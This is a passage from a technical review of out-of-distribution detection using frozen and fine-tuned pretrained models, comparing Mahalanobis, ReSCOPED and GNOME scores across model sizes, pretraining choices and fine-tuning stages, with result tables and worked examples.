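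The other, ReSCOPED, measures whether the familiar data have their usual shape around the input. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from data, with about 8 million parameters. Training it on the frozen features takes two minutes on one graphics processor. To remove noise, the network has to estimate the gradient of the log density, $s(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$, which points towards regions where familiar features $z$ are more common. ReSCOPED compares the squared length of this gradient with the curvature of the log density:

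$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)},\qquad \kappa(z)=-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big)$$

The numerator and denominator of $T$ have the same average over the data. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and $\kappa(z)=d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly every sample has a squared length close to 1,000 and therefore a $T$ close to 1. The centre has the highest density, but random samples almost never land near it, and its $T$ is 0. The global Mahalanobis distance gives the centre the best possible score, while ReSCOPED flags it as atypical.

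Real features are not Gaussian, so their usual value of $T$ need not be 1. ReSCOPED therefore computes $T$ for the familiar training data and fits a smooth density $\hat p$ to the values. A new input's score is

$$S_{\text{ReSCOPED}}(x)=\log\hat p\big(T(f(x))\big)$$

and both unusually low and unusually high values of $T$ count against it.

The gradient also depends on how much noise the diffusion model assumes. Barkley and colleagues chose one noise level by testing street numbers against celebrity faces, then used it throughout. When they tried a range of levels on all 59 pairings, detection was best over a broad middle range for both images and text. They suggest that too little noise leaves irrelevant fine variation in the features, while too much removes relevant differences.

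### DINOv3 from small to large

The main image comparison used the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, all pretrained on the same images. The small version has only 21 million parameters, and *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses it for industrial inspection on devices with little memory. In the hardest tests, the familiar images came from ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar images came from NINCO and from SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. The table again gives AUROC in per cent.

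| Familiar against unfamiliar | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.2 | 83.8 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 against street numbers | Mahalanobis | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
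| | ReSCOPED | 99.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |

Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, the Mahalanobis score rises from 70.7% to 79.7% to 88.7% as model size increases. This is the study's best evidence that size helps, because the near shifts are hard enough to leave room for improvement and both detectors improve at each step.

On the same two tests, the average gap between the detectors shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 to 0.5 as the model grows. Mahalanobis is ahead with the small model and ReSCOPED with the base model, so a developer using a smaller backbone could not have known in advance which to choose. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the backbone improves, because both detectors can then pick up the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their plots of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the familiar features spread out more as the model grows,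 but the unfamiliar ones move even farther from the centre. They don't think the larger models simply make the features more Gaussian.

In the CIFAR tests, the gap between the detectors did not shrink with the larger model. They were already level on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the small model, and on street numbers the gap grew from 0.3 to 1.4 points.

Street numbers are another exception to the benefit of size. As the model grows, the Mahalanobis score falls from 99.7% to 98.3%, which means the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in the wrong order rises more than fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.7%. A developer who mainly expects far shifts of this kind would do better with the smallest model.

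Detection with frozen image models has also improved. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a frozen Vision Transformer scored 67.2% in 2021, while ReSCOPED on the frozen large DINOv3 reaches 94.3%. ReSCOPED uses no labels, and its score is within two points of the fine-tuned model that set the 2021 record. The backbone, its pretraining and the detector all differ between the two frozen-model results, so size explains only part of the gain.

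### Qwen3 and BERT

For text, Barkley and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models and averaged the features of all the tokens in each input. They included BERT, a much older and smaller model, for comparison. In the SST test, film reviews count as familiar and text from other collections counts as unfamiliar. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Frozen backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
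|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

On CLINC150, the set of requests to a dialogue system, both detectors improve with size and stay within a point of each other.

The SST results are less regular. ReSCOPED gains 18.5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, while the Mahalanobis score falls and then recovers, for a net gain of 1.2 points. The gap between the detectors closes almost entirely because ReSCOPED improves. BERT, with about 110 million parameters, still has the best SST result. When unfamiliar text comes from a different source, a simple distance measure on an older model's features can already detect it, and a larger model adds little.

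Barkley and colleagues say these results match or beat methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. That is true of the fine-tuned BERT models in their CLINC150 comparison, the best of which scored 82.1%, but those models used no intent labels. With intent labels, the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98.4% on CLINC150. Their bag-of-words classifier, also trained with labels, reached 91.5%, slightly better than the frozen features of a 4-billion-parameter language model without labels. Frozen features are still useful when a developer has no labels, and ReSCOPED is fast enough to screen a prompt before a language model starts to answer it.

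### Saturated tests

An average can make larger models look better in general when the gain comes from a single test. Barkley and colleagues average the AUROC over nine dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, street numbers and celebrity faces. For DINOv3 with the Mahalanobis distance, that average rises from 98.4% to 99.0% to 99.4% as model size increases. But the small model already scores at least 99.7% on eight of the nine pairs, leaving little room for improvement. The remaining pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, gains 10.6 points and accounts for the entire rise, while the other eight fall slightly on average.

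Saturation also weakens evidence that detectors converge, since two detectors that both score nearly 100% can't differ by much. With the small model, their nine-pair averages differ by only 0.1 points. The ImageNet-200 tests avoid this problem because both detectors score about 88%, which leaves room for them to differ.

### Size against model family

The 59 pairings include only two size series, one for DINOv3 and one for Qwen3, with three models in each. Within a series, larger models usually have more features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better features from the effect of more features.

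Models of the same size can differ as much in out-of-distribution detection as models of different sizes. Barkley and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to test four base-sized image models, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Base-sized model | AUROC against CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC against street numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Vision Transformer | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| DINO | 89.5 | 76.1 |
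| DINOv2 | 95.2 | 82.9 |
| DINOv3 | 92.3 | 99.0 |

Switching from base DINOv3 to base DINOv2 gains nearly three points on the near shift but loses 16 on the far one. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the test, and a chart that put all these models on one axis of size or quality would hide that.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compares base and large models from more families, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. DeiT3 is a Vision Transformer trained with a revised supervised method. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent over five unfamiliar datasets, where lower is better.

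| Family | Nearest neighbour, base | Nearest neighbour, large | MSP, base | MSP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 47.7 | 34.3 | 53.7 | 44.8 |
| DeiT3 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| CLIP | 32.5 | 30.1 | 49.0 | 45.0 |

With the nearest-neighbour score, the larger Vision Transformer accepts 13 points fewer unfamiliar images than the smaller one. The larger DeiT3 gains only about one point with that score, and is slightly worse at detection with MSP. The base CLIP model also beats the large Vision Transformer on the nearest-neighbour score. For the Mahalanobis detectors, Janiak and colleagues found only a mild trend with size and broader pretraining, and models that were over ten points more accurate than others were often no better at detection. Size is therefore a weak guide for choosing between model families, although the larger model within a family is usually the safer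 choice.

### Larger image models

Barkley and colleagues tested DINOv3 only up to its large version, but the biggest model in the family has 7 billion parameters. *ReFP-AD* (2026) tested that model on industrial defect detection, where the detector learns from images of defect-free products and has to flag faulty ones. Replacing the largest DINOv2 model with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 lowered the image-level AUROC from 98.6% to 98.2% on one dataset and from 97.3% to 96.8% on another, even though the features grew from 1,536 to 4,096 numbers per image patch. Scores on both datasets are already close to the maximum and the two models belong to different generations, so the result does not rule out a gain from size on harder tests. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection errors remain even with the largest DINOv2.

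The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model helps with a related task, recognising fake images from unfamiliar generators. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), accuracy on this task rose steadily with DINOv3's size but barely changed with DINOv2's. The experiment measures accuracy under distribution shift rather than out-of-distribution detection. Accuracy also does not always rise with size. In *OODBench* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model was more accurate than the 7-billion version on unusual images from three of four datasets.

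### Language models up to 52 billion parameters

The widest range of sizes comes from an older experiment by Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The familiar data were ordinary requests for help, and the unfamiliar data were attempts to obtain harmful answers. The detector used a simplified relative Mahalanobis score, which needs no classes:

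$$S_{\text{simp}}(x)=-\Big[(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)-(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)\Big]$$

$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variance of each feature but drops the correlations between features. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that comes from individual features being extreme, so the score mainly reflects unusual combinations. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Inputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same diagonal distance, 2, but their full distances are about 1 and 20 because the features normally rise and fall together. So the score is about 1 for the first and −18 for the second.

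Without examples of harmful requests, detection improved with model size, and the best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of the largest model. Adding a few examples helped more than increasing size. With ten, the 13-million-parameter model reached 86%, slightly better than a model 4,000 times its size without examples. Size still helped when examples were available, as the largest model reached 94% with the same ten. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to the smaller models' results with 30 examples, and the curve accurately predicted the AUROC of models more than ten times larger. The improvement was therefore smooth on this dataset, though a curve fitted to one model family and one pair of datasets is weak evidence about others.

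Later work on language models also reports gains from size, but often for systems that combine a detector with other components. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of LLaMA models of several sizes as detectors. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) paired safety classifiers with out-of-distribution detectors and found that the pairs caught more failures as the models grew. Adding a detector to a small safety classifier raised the share of failures caught more than switching to a classifier 20 times as large did.

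## Comparisons across pretraining data and objectives

Image models of the same size can differ widely in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, so pretraining must matter. The main possible causes are the data and the objective, which is the task a network learns during pretraining. Their effects are hard to separate because new models usually differ from earlier ones in both.

### Frozen base-sized models

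*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six frozen Vision Transformers of base size. DINO, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, learned from images alone. OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The familiar data were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the main unfamiliar data were iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The image-only models used the nearest-neighbour score, and each caption-trained model used the best of four general-purpose scores.

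DINOv2 did best, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% against 54.2% for SigLIP. Some of that gap comes from the choice of detection scores, because none of the four tried on the caption-trained models was designed for CLIP. The table compares averages on the same four datasets, and its NegLabel figure comes from earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

| Model and score | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
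| CLIP, NegLabel | 25.4 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 29.3 |
| Network trained only on ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 38.0 |
| DINOv2, MSP | 40.9 |
| CLIP, MCM | 42.7 |
| SigLIP, best of four scores | 54.2 |

With NegLabel, a frozen CLIP model beats DINOv2 on these far shifts. DINOv2 also loses much of its lead when the score is MSP.

In their text, Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP on two harder test sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O. The 8.9% isn't in any of their tables, and it is hard to believe because it would mean that DINOv2 makes fewer errors on images that closely resemble ImageNet classes than on images that plainly differ. If the two sets average 8.9%, the figure for NINCO can't be above 17.8%. Janiak and colleagues measured 54.7% on NINCO for a base DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score, and none of the ten scores they tried got it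 below 35.2%. DINOv2 probably still leads on near shifts, since the best CLIP method in the earlier comparison accepted 62% of NINCO, but the lead is far smaller than Zhao and colleagues' text implies.

The test on OpenImages, another image collection, is better documented. It used 1,000 random classes as familiar and another 1,000 as unfamiliar. DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 8.2%, and the best CLIP-based method, which trains extra prompts, had 9.9%. When the unfamiliar classes were closely related to the familiar ones, the figures rose to 17.2% and 29.9%, respectively.

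Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. CLIP learns to match a whole image to its caption, and a caption such as "a bird on a branch" fits hundreds of species, so its training does little to preserve the details that separate them. DINOv2's training includes predicting hidden parts of an image, which depends on such details. But caption training is not the only way to lose fine detail, since a network trained on ImageNet labels, with no captions, accepted 33.2% of the closely related classes, slightly more than the CLIP-based method did.

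CLIP also learned from different data than DINOv2. It was trained on captioned web images, while DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images that its developers selected for their similarity to ImageNet and other curated collections. DINOv2 also divides images into slightly smaller patches. The experiment can't show which of these differences produced DINOv2's lead.

### Changing the data or the objective alone

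Janiak and colleagues' results allow closer comparisons because they include base-sized transformers that were all trained last on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the average FPR95 (%) across five unfamiliar datasets. The last column uses the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one.

| Pretraining before the ImageNet stage | Accuracy | MSP | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis, scaled |
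|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeiT3) | 83.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Masked autoencoding on ImageNet | 83.5 | 54.2 | 44.4 | 40.3 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k (DeiT3) | 85.0 | 56.7 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| Captions, LAION-2B (CLIP) | 84.7 | 55.2 | 41.1 | 38.2 |
| Captions, then labels from ImageNet-12k (CLIP) | 85.4 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 27.8 |

The first two models learned from the same images and are equally accurate. Masked autoencoding lowered the error by about three points with either feature score. The two DeiT3 models have the same architecture and similar training recipes, and adding ImageNet-21k lowered the error by 7 to 10 points. In this small set of models, broader labelled data helped more than a change of objective. The error with MSP barely changed in either comparison, so the benefit was in the features.

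A larger set of matched pairs supports the result for data. Müller and Hein tested 44 models for *Mahalanobis++*, including ten network designs both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With scaled features, pretraining lowered the average FPR95 in all ten pairs, by between 4 and 20 points. MSP improved in nine of the pairs. Convolutional networks gained as much as transformers, whereas ResNets gained little in the 2021 studies. For example, the FPR95 of the base ConvNeXt V2 fell from 37.5% to 21.0%. The models are public checkpoints rather than a controlled experiment, so settings such as image size can differ within a pair.

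The training recipe can matter as much as the data. Müller and Hein include four versions of the same base ViT, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k but with different augmentation, regularisation and fine-tuning. With the unscaled Mahalanobis distance, their FPR95 ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. The version with the highest FPR95 was the most accurate classifier of the four, yet it detected worse than a ViT trained only on ImageNet, which had an FPR95 of 49.6%. Scaling the features narrowed the range to 27.5–38.2%. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a similar pattern in torchvision, a widely used library of image models, where later versions classify ImageNet better but detect unfamiliar images much worse.

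Some researchers put more weight on the objective. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) argues that a classifier can learn only the patterns that separate its classes, while a network that reconstructs hidden patches has to learn what the images are like as a whole. In *MOODv2* (2024), masked image modelling beat both classification and contrastive pretraining with every type of score tested.

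Masking alone does not guarantee good frozen features. Janiak and colleagues tested a base EVA-02 model pretrained only by masked modelling. Its average FPR95 with the nearest-neighbour score was 54.7%, compared with 40.2% for DINOv2, which combines masking with the older DINO objective. The DINO objective alone was not enough either, since DINO trailed a supervised ViT of similar accuracy in the 2021 tests by Fort and colleagues.

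### A survey of 525 classifiers

Galil compared training choices across 525 public ImageNet classifiers, using a test whose difficulty adapts to each model. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-21k, excluding ImageNet's own classes, their broader categories and subcategories, and classes that show parts of the same object. For each model, Galil ranked the remaining classes by the model's average confidence on 150 images per class, then formed 11 groups of 1,000 classes with adjacent ranks, from easiest to hardest. Galil then measured AUROC on 50 other images per class.

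Each model is therefore tested on the classes that are hard for it. This avoids a bias in ImageNet-O, which consists of images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50, but two models at the same level are usually tested on different images. The comparison is still sound at the hardest level. If model A does better on its own worst group than model B does on B's worst group, A would also do better than B on B's worst group, because no group is harder for A than its own worst group.

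To isolate the effect of each training choice, Galil compared pairs of models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. ImageNet-21k pretraining helped most at the four easiest levels, and distillation helped most at the harder ones. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images, made little difference. The unfamiliar classes also come from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained models had probably trained on many of them, with labels, which may have inflated the benefit of pretraining.

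The best detectors were all Vision Transformers trained with certain recipes. Other recipes gave ordinary results with a similar amount of data. Accuracy predicted detection performance fairly well across all models (rank correlation 0.65), but less well among the most accurate fifth (0.34 to 0.43).

CLIP's results depended on difficulty. When the score was an image's highest similarity to any class name, the best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models but fell below the median at the hardest level. Galil also compared three ResNet-50s that differed only in training. The CLIP version did better than the ImageNet-trained and semi-supervised versions up to level six and worse at higher levels.

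Galil's explanation is about the class names, while Zhao and colleagues' is about the image features. The phrases "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may match any butterfly to "monarch butterfly" even when it looks quite different from a monarch. Both explanations could be right, and both predict trouble with near shifts.

### The amount of pretraining data

No study appears to have varied only the amount of pretraining data while keeping its source, the objective and the network fixed. ImageNet-21k has more images than ImageNet but also about 20 times as many classes, so the matched pairs above can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

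The closest evidence comes from CLIP models trained on different collections of captioned images. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tested them with the MCM detection method and found that, among models with the same training source, more accurate models detected unfamiliar images better. The relationship changed across sources. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) concludes that the distribution of the training data affects detection more than its quantity does.

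Janiak and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The DeiT3 model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 14 million labelled images, is slightly better at detection with both feature scores than the CLIP model pretrained on about 2 billion captioned images, and the two models have nearly equal accuracy. The choice of data may matter most for strong models. In a survey of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that its effect on detection grew once ImageNet accuracy reached about 75%.

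### What makes features suit a distance score

Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis distance's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance. The first implies that feature vectors in many dimensions have nearly the same length, which is easy to check. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 31.6, and about 95% of vectors fall between 30.2 and 33.0. In many pretrained networks, feature vector lengths vary far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within classes and between them.

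For the second assumption, they measured how far the covariance $\Sigma_i$ of each class departs from the shared covariance $\Sigma$. With $u$ a random direction and $d$ the number of features,

$$D_i=\mathbb E_u\big[(u^{\top}A_iu)^2\big]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_i^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_i)^2}{d(d+2)},\qquad A_i=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_i-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

A class's $D_i$ is 0 if its covariance equals the shared one and 1 if it has twice the shared variance in every direction. The average across classes was 0.05 for a ViT on which the Mahalanobis distance works well and 0.26 for SwinV2, another transformer. SwinV2 classifies more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%), but it accepted 58.2% of NINCO images as in-distribution, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

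In SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors get small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they are familiar, so the detector accepts them. An image of a single plain colour activates the network weakly and produces a short vector, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors can fail on inputs that look trivially easy. Of 17 kinds of synthetic image, SwinV2 failed on 10 and a CLIP-pretrained ViT failed on 14, where failure means accepting at least 10% of the images. After Müller and Hein scaled every vector to length one, both models passed on all 17, and SwinV2's error on NINCO fell to 31.3%. The ViT's error on NINCO rose to 35.7%, since its vector lengths were already well behaved.

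Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the familiar features that predicts detection across models. Their best summary multiplies two quantities. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality $m$, the number of directions in which the data spread around a typical point. They estimate it at each point from the distances $r_j$ to its $k=50$ nearest neighbours and average the results:

$$m(z)=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\Big]^{-1}$$

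In high dimensions most neighbours lie almost as far away as the $k$-th, so the logarithms are close to zero and $m$ is large. The other quantity is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means classes vary along only a few directions. Models with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to be better detectors.

They also used the product to choose how strongly to rescale the features, with $z\mapsto z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 0 changes nothing, 1 gives every vector length one, and 0.5 turns lengths of 4 and 9 into 2 and 3. Averaged over 12 models, the chosen values gave an FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for $\beta=1$ and 37.2% for no scaling, so most of the modest gain comes from ordinary normalisation. Within a single model, the chosen $\beta$ is usually the one that maximises $m|s|$, although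 across models a lower product goes with better detection. The product is therefore better evidence that geometry and detection are linked than that one causes the other.

Pretraining also affects which distance score works better. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels and not fine-tuned on ImageNet, switching to the relative Mahalanobis score lowered the error on NINCO from 64.1% to 45.1%. For DINOv2, the same switch raised the error from 42.4% to 57.7%.

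## Language models tested before and after fine-tuning

Testing one pretrained model before, during and after fine-tuning shows the effect of fine-tuning on detection more clearly than comparing released models, which also differ in their data, objectives and training recipes. Two studies from 2023 did this with the base-sized RoBERTa, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Uppaal, Hu and Li conclude in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that the frozen model detects text from another domain almost perfectly and that fine-tuning makes it worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* that fine-tuning helps detect semantic shift but badly harms detection of non-semantic shift.

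### One model over ten epochs

Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and seven other collections as the unfamiliar data, including film reviews, image captions, news and requests to a dialogue system. They call the frozen detector "zero-shot" because no weights change, but it uses labelled familiar texts to compute the class means for the Mahalanobis distance.

The frozen model had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven collections and 1.2% on the seventh, IMDB's film reviews. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, FPR95 was between 8.7% and 28.5%. Two other fine-tuning objectives gave similar results. The researchers also tested a change of source alone, with IMDB's long reviews as familiar and the short ones in SST-2 as unfamiliar. FPR95 rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 61.8% after it.

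The result reversed when both groups of text came from one source. In the News Category dataset of HuffPost items, the researchers treated topics such as politics, crime and business as familiar and topics such as food, travel and weddings as unfamiliar. The frozen model accepted 93.9% of the unfamiliar items, little better than guessing, while the fine-tuned model accepted 47.9%.

The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, in per cent, as fine-tuning went on.

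| Epochs of fine-tuning | 20 Newsgroups against RTE | IMDB against SST-2 | News topics against other news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 82.9 |
| 3 | 95.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 88.7 |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early, which barely lowers accuracy on IMDB. Between the first and tenth epochs, accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 93.9%, while FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. Stopping early helps less on 20 Newsgroups, where the first epoch raised FPR95 from 0% to 22.1%. The next nine added only about six points and raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.8%.

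Confidence scores behaved differently from distances. On the newsgroup test, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 83.3% after ten, but stayed well below that of the Mahalanobis distance. The frozen model's failure on news topics was partly due to the choice of score, since switching to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUROC from 55.0% to 81.6%. Fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC further, to 92.4%.

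The geometry of the features is consistent with these results. In the frozen model, the centres of the newsgroup classes are only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from the centre of its class. The classes therefore overlap in one tight cluster, with text from other sources outside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class centres are about 90 degrees apart. This leaves space between the clusters for unfamiliar text, so a post on a new topic no longer falls among the familiar ones.

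A linear probe leaves the model's features unchanged, but the best one reached only 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs.

### New classes against new sources

Chen and colleagues built eight tests, each dominated by one kind of shift. For non-semantic shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and toxic-comment data from Twitter with similar data from Wikipedia (the Jigsaw dataset). Each dataset in a pair served in turn as the familiar data. For semantic shift, they used unseen classes from two news datasets and two sets of dialogue requests. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the Mahalanobis distance on frozen and fine-tuned features, and for GNOME, the paper's method of combining them.

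| Familiar data | Shift | Frozen | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Source | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | Source | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Twitter | Source | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Jigsaw | Source | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| News Category | Classes | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AG News | Classes | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ROSTD | Classes | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC150 | Classes | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
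| Mean | | 50.3 | 57.4 | 36.5 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four tests with a new source and better in all four with new classes. BERT and the larger RoBERTa showed the same pattern.

The two studies agree wherever they ran the same kind of test. Both found that fine-tuning ruins an IMDB-trained model's ability to detect SST-2 reviews but improves detection of new topics in News Category. Much of their apparent disagreement comes from terminology. Uppaal and colleagues classify newsgroup posts tested against other collections as "semantic shift" because the topics are new, but the source is new as well. Chen and colleagues put such pairs in a separate cross-task group, where the frozen model again did better on 20 Newsgroups, with an FPR95 of 0.01% against 15.8% for the fine-tuned model.

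How well a model detects unfamiliar text depends on the familiar data it is compared with. Both studies used CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test requests as unfamiliar text. At the 95% threshold, frozen RoBERTa caught essentially all of them when the familiar data were newsgroup posts, but it accepted 73.3% when the familiar data were requests that the dialogue system supports. Unsupported requests differ from newsgroup posts in almost every respect, but they differ from supported requests only in what the user wants. Fine-tuning on intents teaches the model that distinction, which is why Podolskiy and colleagues got their best results on this dataset from fine-tuned transformers.

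The type of shift doesn't fully explain the results, since frozen features did far worse on toxic comments than on film reviews, although both tests change only the source. The results also depend on which tokens and layers supply the features. Chen and colleagues' main tests use the feature vector of the first token. When they averaged all the tokens in the first and last layers instead, the frozen model's mean FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on new classes but rose by six points on new sources. Fine-tuned features still did better on new classes, at 33.9%, but the gap shrank from 37 points to 14.

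### What fine-tuning discards

IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews average 19, so a detector could separate them by length alone. But length does not help classify sentiment, so fine-tuning a network only on sentiment may discard that information. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on RoBERTa's features at successive stages of fine-tuning on SST-2 to predict a sentence's length and whether its word order had changed. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on sentiment rose, but accuracy on both of these tasks fell, as did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews.

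Text length may also explain the one imperfect score in Uppaal and colleagues' newsgroup tests. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, and IMDB is the only one of the seven unfamiliar collections with texts of similar length. The frozen model still caught nearly 99% of IMDB reviews, so it must have used other cues too. Near-perfect detection between such different collections is weak evidence of how well the model would detect harder changes of source.

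Chen and colleagues also tried to protect the pretrained features, because a correlation over the course of training can't prove that the lost information caused the worse detection. An optimiser designed to limit forgetting lowered the mean FPR95 on new sources from 81.0% to 78.4%, and a tenfold higher learning rate for the final layer lowered it to 76.2%. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network, a method from theoretical work on feature distortion in linear networks, lowered it to 60.3%. These reductions support their explanation, but every version remained far above the frozen model's 29.9%, and the probe-first method raised the error on new classes from 33.9% to 41.6%.

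The loss matters less if the classifier stays accurate on the new source. Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy tends to drop when the source changes, so a cautious system should reject the text where mistakes could cause serious harm.

### GNOME

GNOME keeps both models. It computes one Mahalanobis distance from the frozen features, $d_{\text{pre}}$, and one from the fine-tuned features, $d_{\text{ft}}$. The two can have very different scales, so the method subtracts the mean $\mu$ of each distance on familiar validation text and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ before averaging:

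$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac12\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose that on familiar text the frozen distance has a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 20, and the fine-tuned distance has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100. A text from a new source has a frozen distance of 800 and a fine-tuned distance of 600. The first is five standard deviations above its mean and the second is equal to its mean, so the text scores −2.5. A slightly unusual familiar text, with both distances at 700, scores −0.5. The raw distances average 700 for both texts, so without the scaling they would get the same score.

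In the experiments, removing the scaling raised the mean FPR95 on new sources from 36.9% to 44.0% but lowered it on new classes from 36.1% to 33.3%.

GNOME has the lowest average error in the table above, but it usually does somewhat worse than whichever of its two parts suits the shift, because the other part adds noise. A developer who knew what kind of unfamiliar text to expect could weight the better part more heavily or use it alone. Without that knowledge, the developer needs both parts, which requires a second pass through the pretrained model for every input. This is a better use of computation than the usual alternative of averaging the distances of five fine-tuned models, which lowered the mean error only from 57.4% to 55.4%. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also uses both a pretrained and a fine-tuned model, comparing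 the likelihoods they give to a text.

### Adaptation without class labels

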